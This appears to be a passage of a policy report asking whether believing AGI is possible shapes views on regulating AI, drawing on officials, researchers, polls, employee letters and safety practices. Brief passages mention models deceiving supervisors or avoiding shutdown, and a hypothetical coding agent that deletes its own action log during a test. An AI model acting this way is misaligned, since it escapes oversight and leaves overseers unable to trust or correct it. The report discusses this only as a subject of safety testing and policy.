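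Sacks concluded that power was spread among competitors. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he described the situation as "Goldilocks", with five large American companies competing, but added that "this could change". His conclusion can easily lead to opposing regulation, because a government has less reason to intervene if competition already stops one company or model from dominating.

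Sacks's argument is about how AGI would arrive, not whether it is possible. Five companies could build AGI within a few months of one another without any pulling far ahead. Competition also does little to stop a criminal from misusing a model, and it may lead companies to cut testing short to release first. His observations therefore count against one account of how AI could become dangerous, but not against the others that legislators might want to address.

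#### Sriram Krishnan and "imminent" AGI

In a post, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, which quotes the post, objects that officials who say this turn out, when pressed, to mean a very short period by "imminent", but then make policy as if AGI were certain to be decades away.

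This objection is serious because the two claims have different consequences for the law. If AGI won't arrive within two years but might arrive within ten, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law and two more to set up a regulator should start now. It could safely wait only if AGI were unlikely for much longer than those five years, which one disappointing model in 2025 could not have shown.

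Krishnan worked on a national framework for regulating AI and has since left the White House, according to The Jerusalem Post. He was therefore not opposed to all regulation, but a single national framework can appeal to people who want fewer rules because it might replace stricter state laws.

#### What happened to the argument in 2026

AI improved a great deal over the following year, but Sacks still opposed strict regulation and gave other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he equated calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance. In August, he complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state agencies that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

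This suggests that Sacks's opposition to regulation did not depend on doubt about a rapid take-off. If so, convincing him that AGI was close would probably not have changed his position on the law. It doesn't show that he was insincere in 2025, since a person can have several reasons for one opinion.

The race argument is also stronger if AGI is near, because a country that fell behind would lose more. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Officials can therefore oppose regulation whether they think powerful AI is too far away to need it or so close that the country can't risk a delay.

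### Two method doubters and one bill

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think that language models will not lead to AGI, but they took opposite sides on SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

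LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. He considered fears of human extinction premature, as his comparison with jet engines suggests, and thought a law based on them would burden researchers and discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. He wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead, such as driving or medical diagnosis.

Marcus supported the bill because he considered present systems unreliable and did not trust companies to police themselves. He had the same reasons for proposing to the Senate that systems undergo safety reviews before release. His case therefore did not depend on AGI.

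The bill's text supports Marcus on one point, because its list of disasters included attacks that a person might carry out with a model's help, and nothing in it would have applied only to AGI. Doubt about AGI was therefore not enough reason for LeCun to oppose the bill. He also needed to believe that models would give attackers little help, or that the law would do more harm than good. He and Marcus differed much more over those beliefs than over AGI.

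Other AI researchers sympathise with parts of both positions. In the mid-2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, which fits Marcus's support for duties on developers. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, which fits LeCun's worry about the bill. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report whether believers and doubters differed on these questions.

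### What the public wants from regulators

Large majorities of Americans support safety rules for AI, including many who don't expect AGI soon. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

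The institute is a campaigning organisation and published the poll at about the same time as a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a reason to look closely at how it worded and combined the answers. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing and people who would never accept it, so it does not measure support for a permanent ban.

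Polls by organisations with no such campaign found similar unease a year later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Associated Press poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe both surveyed US adults. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

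| Pollster | Published | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | It is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% |
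| Bryson Gillette | October 2026 | Companies should not build superintelligent AI | 58% |

Only 30% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll chose to stop AI development, about half the share who wanted to delay or forbid superhuman AI in the Future of Life Institute's poll. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow development, and 47% did. They were also asked about "powerful AI systems", which sounds less alarming than superhuman AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

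#### Whether support depends on expecting AGI

None of these polls asked people whether they thought AGI was possible, but the answers put some limits on how much that belief could matter. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Since 86% supported independent safety standards, at least 53% of all respondents supported them without choosing AI agents as the greater worry.

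Even people who did not fear extinction often supported standards. A quarter of respondents were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 14% of the whole sample did not support the standards, so at least 44% of that quarter must have supported them.

In the Morning Consult poll from the same month, 44% of Americans with an opinion expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If both polls represent the public fairly well, roughly 42% or more of Americans support safety standards without expecting such an advance by then, though some of them may expect it a few years later.

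The Bryson Gillette survey is harder to use in this way. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% of respondents thought people would keep little or no control over it if it were built. A respondent who thought such AI impossible could still give that answer and oppose trying to build it, perhaps because the attempt would waste money and electricity.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, controlling for politics, income, education and contact with AI. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The predictors did not include whether respondents expected AGI.

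In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trust could matter a lot, because someone who distrusts those leaders has a reason to want outside inspectors regardless of what the companies' products can do.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* suggests that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI laws. This is plausible but still a prediction, and the forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment did not raise support for policies on jobs.

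### Believers who run AI companies or work for them

AI companies are a clearer test of whether believing AGI is possible leads people to support regulation, because many of their leaders and employees openly expect very powerful AI. Some have asked for strict rules, and others have resisted them.

#### Letters from employees

Employees of AI companies have written or signed several appeals since 2024. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to deal with risks more transparently. Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence when campaigners published it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could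 "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The increase from two to 1,100 signatories doesn't show that concern grew by that much, since the requests were very different. A ban on superintelligence would end a project that the signatories' employers were pursuing, whereas work on ways to control its pace would let it continue. Signing is also less risky for an employee when 1,100 people sign than when only two do.

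The 2026 letter makes most sense for people who think AI could soon do much of the work of AI research. If each model helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for people to check each model properly. An employee who thinks that models will never manage original research has little reason to fear this, though they might still sign the letter because they worry about rushed products.

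#### Dario Amodei's proposals

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have independent evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

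Doubters and believers could agree on some of these measures. An engineer who thinks AGI is impossible might welcome outside tests, because a company has an incentive to overlook faults in its own product. But the waiting period addresses only the danger that AI will speed up its own development, so a doubter would expect it to delay a company by two or three months without protecting anyone.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could gain if the cost of complying kept out new competitors. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and a proposal can serve both a company's interests and the public's. Legislators would need to judge each measure by its effects, such as whether outside testers would find faults the company had missed.

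#### Sam Altman's changes of position

Altman is a believer whose opinion of regulation has changed. In May 2023 he told Congress that "people and our institutions need time to update and adjust" to more capable AI, and urged legislators to consider regulation. In May 2025, four months after writing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he warned senators against requiring government approval before companies release a model. In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

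Altman expected very powerful AI throughout, so that expectation alone can't explain why his position changed. Public opinion, the government in office, competition from other companies and new evidence of danger all changed over the same three years. The AGI believers in the UCL survey were also more in favor of speed than other researchers. Believers may favor speed because they hope for large benefits or because they worry that a less careful rival will build AGI first.

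#### A company led by a method doubter

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company working on an alternative to language models. Its researchers are trying to build *world models*, which learn to predict what will happen in a physical environment. A system could use such a model to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

LeCun's approach to safety follows from this design. He proposes giving each system fixed objectives, or guardrails, so that it can choose only plans that satisfy them. For example, a household robot holding a knife would reject any plan that brought the knife near a person. LeCun argues that such a machine would be easier to control than a language model, which produces text without checking it against an explicit goal.

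This is safety work, even though LeCun rejects the main current route to AGI. It also faces Russell's alignment problem, since a robot that keeps the knife away from people might still leave it where a child can reach it. LeCun expects engineers to find and correct such mistakes gradually, as they did with aircraft, whereas Russell worries that a capable enough machine might resist correction. They therefore disagree mostly about whether people can keep control of such machines, and much less about whether human-level AI is possible.

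### Which safety practices require a belief in AGI

Many practices recommended for AI companies would be useful even if AGI were impossible. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 experts about 50 practices for companies that aim to build AGI. Ninety-eight percent supported assessing risks before release, having outsiders audit models, and red-teaming. Each of these practices can find ordinary faults, so a respondent could support them without expecting any of the companies to build AGI.

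Other practices have little purpose unless AI becomes much more capable. The table gives the most likely reasoning of an engineer who firmly believes AGI is impossible.

| Practice | Would the engineer want it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and red-teaming before release | Yes | Present systems make mistakes, and attackers can manipulate them |
| Monitoring after release and reporting incidents | Yes | Customers use products in ways that nobody tested |
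| Protecting a trained model from theft | Yes | Competitors and criminals could use a stolen copy |
| Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon | Probably | Narrow AI might be enough, if it is good at biology or chemistry |
| Testing whether a model deceives its supervisors or avoids shutdown | Perhaps | An agent that controls real accounts or machines could do damage without being generally intelligent |
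| Waiting before a model helps to build its successor | Probably not | The danger depends on AI that can do much of the research |
| Planning how to regain control of a system more capable than its developers | No | The engineer thinks no such system will exist |

The fourth and fifth rows have become easier for doubters to accept as companies have given AI agents more to do. An engineer who has seen an agent ignore an instruction can want a reliable way to stop it without having a theory of superintelligence.

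Most AI researchers already do some of the work in the first row. Among the AAAI respondents who answered questions about evaluation, 90% spent more than a tenth of their working time on it, and 30% spent more than three tenths. Three quarters agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, which gave them a scientific reason to want better tests, apart from any concern about danger.

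Believers and doubters might still respond differently to the same test result. Suppose a coding agent deletes the log that records its actions during a test. A doubter may treat this as a bug, fix it and release the product on schedule. A believer may see an early sign of a system escaping supervision and want to delay the release until someone knows why it happened. Researchers would miss this difference if their survey covered only whether the company tests its agents.

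### What nobody has measured about employees

No known study links what individual employees believe about AGI to what they do about safety. Researchers could test for a link by asking engineers at several companies about AGI and comparing their answers with records of the tests they ran, the concerns they raised and the releases they delayed. They would need to include companies that use AI in ordinary products, because a leading developer may employ too few sceptics to compare with the rest, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests.

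Researchers have studied safety practice itself in more detail. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews about five years of interviews, surveys and workshops with people who work on AI in companies. It emphasizes that responsible practice consists of everyday decisions and trade-offs as well as abstract principles. An engineer's schedule, manager and budget could therefore affect how much testing happens, whatever the engineer thinks about AGI.

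One AAAI respondent complained, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs." The students may have disagreed with their teacher about the risks, or they may have agreed and then taken jobs that gave them little say.

A Movchan Agency survey suggests that fear can keep employees from acting on their concerns. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing company shares.

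The 82% figure may be too high, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. It also groups people who kept quiet about a chatbot's wrong answers with people who feared a loss of control. But even if the true figure is much lower, a company could employ many people who believe that AI is dangerous and still hear few objections before a release.
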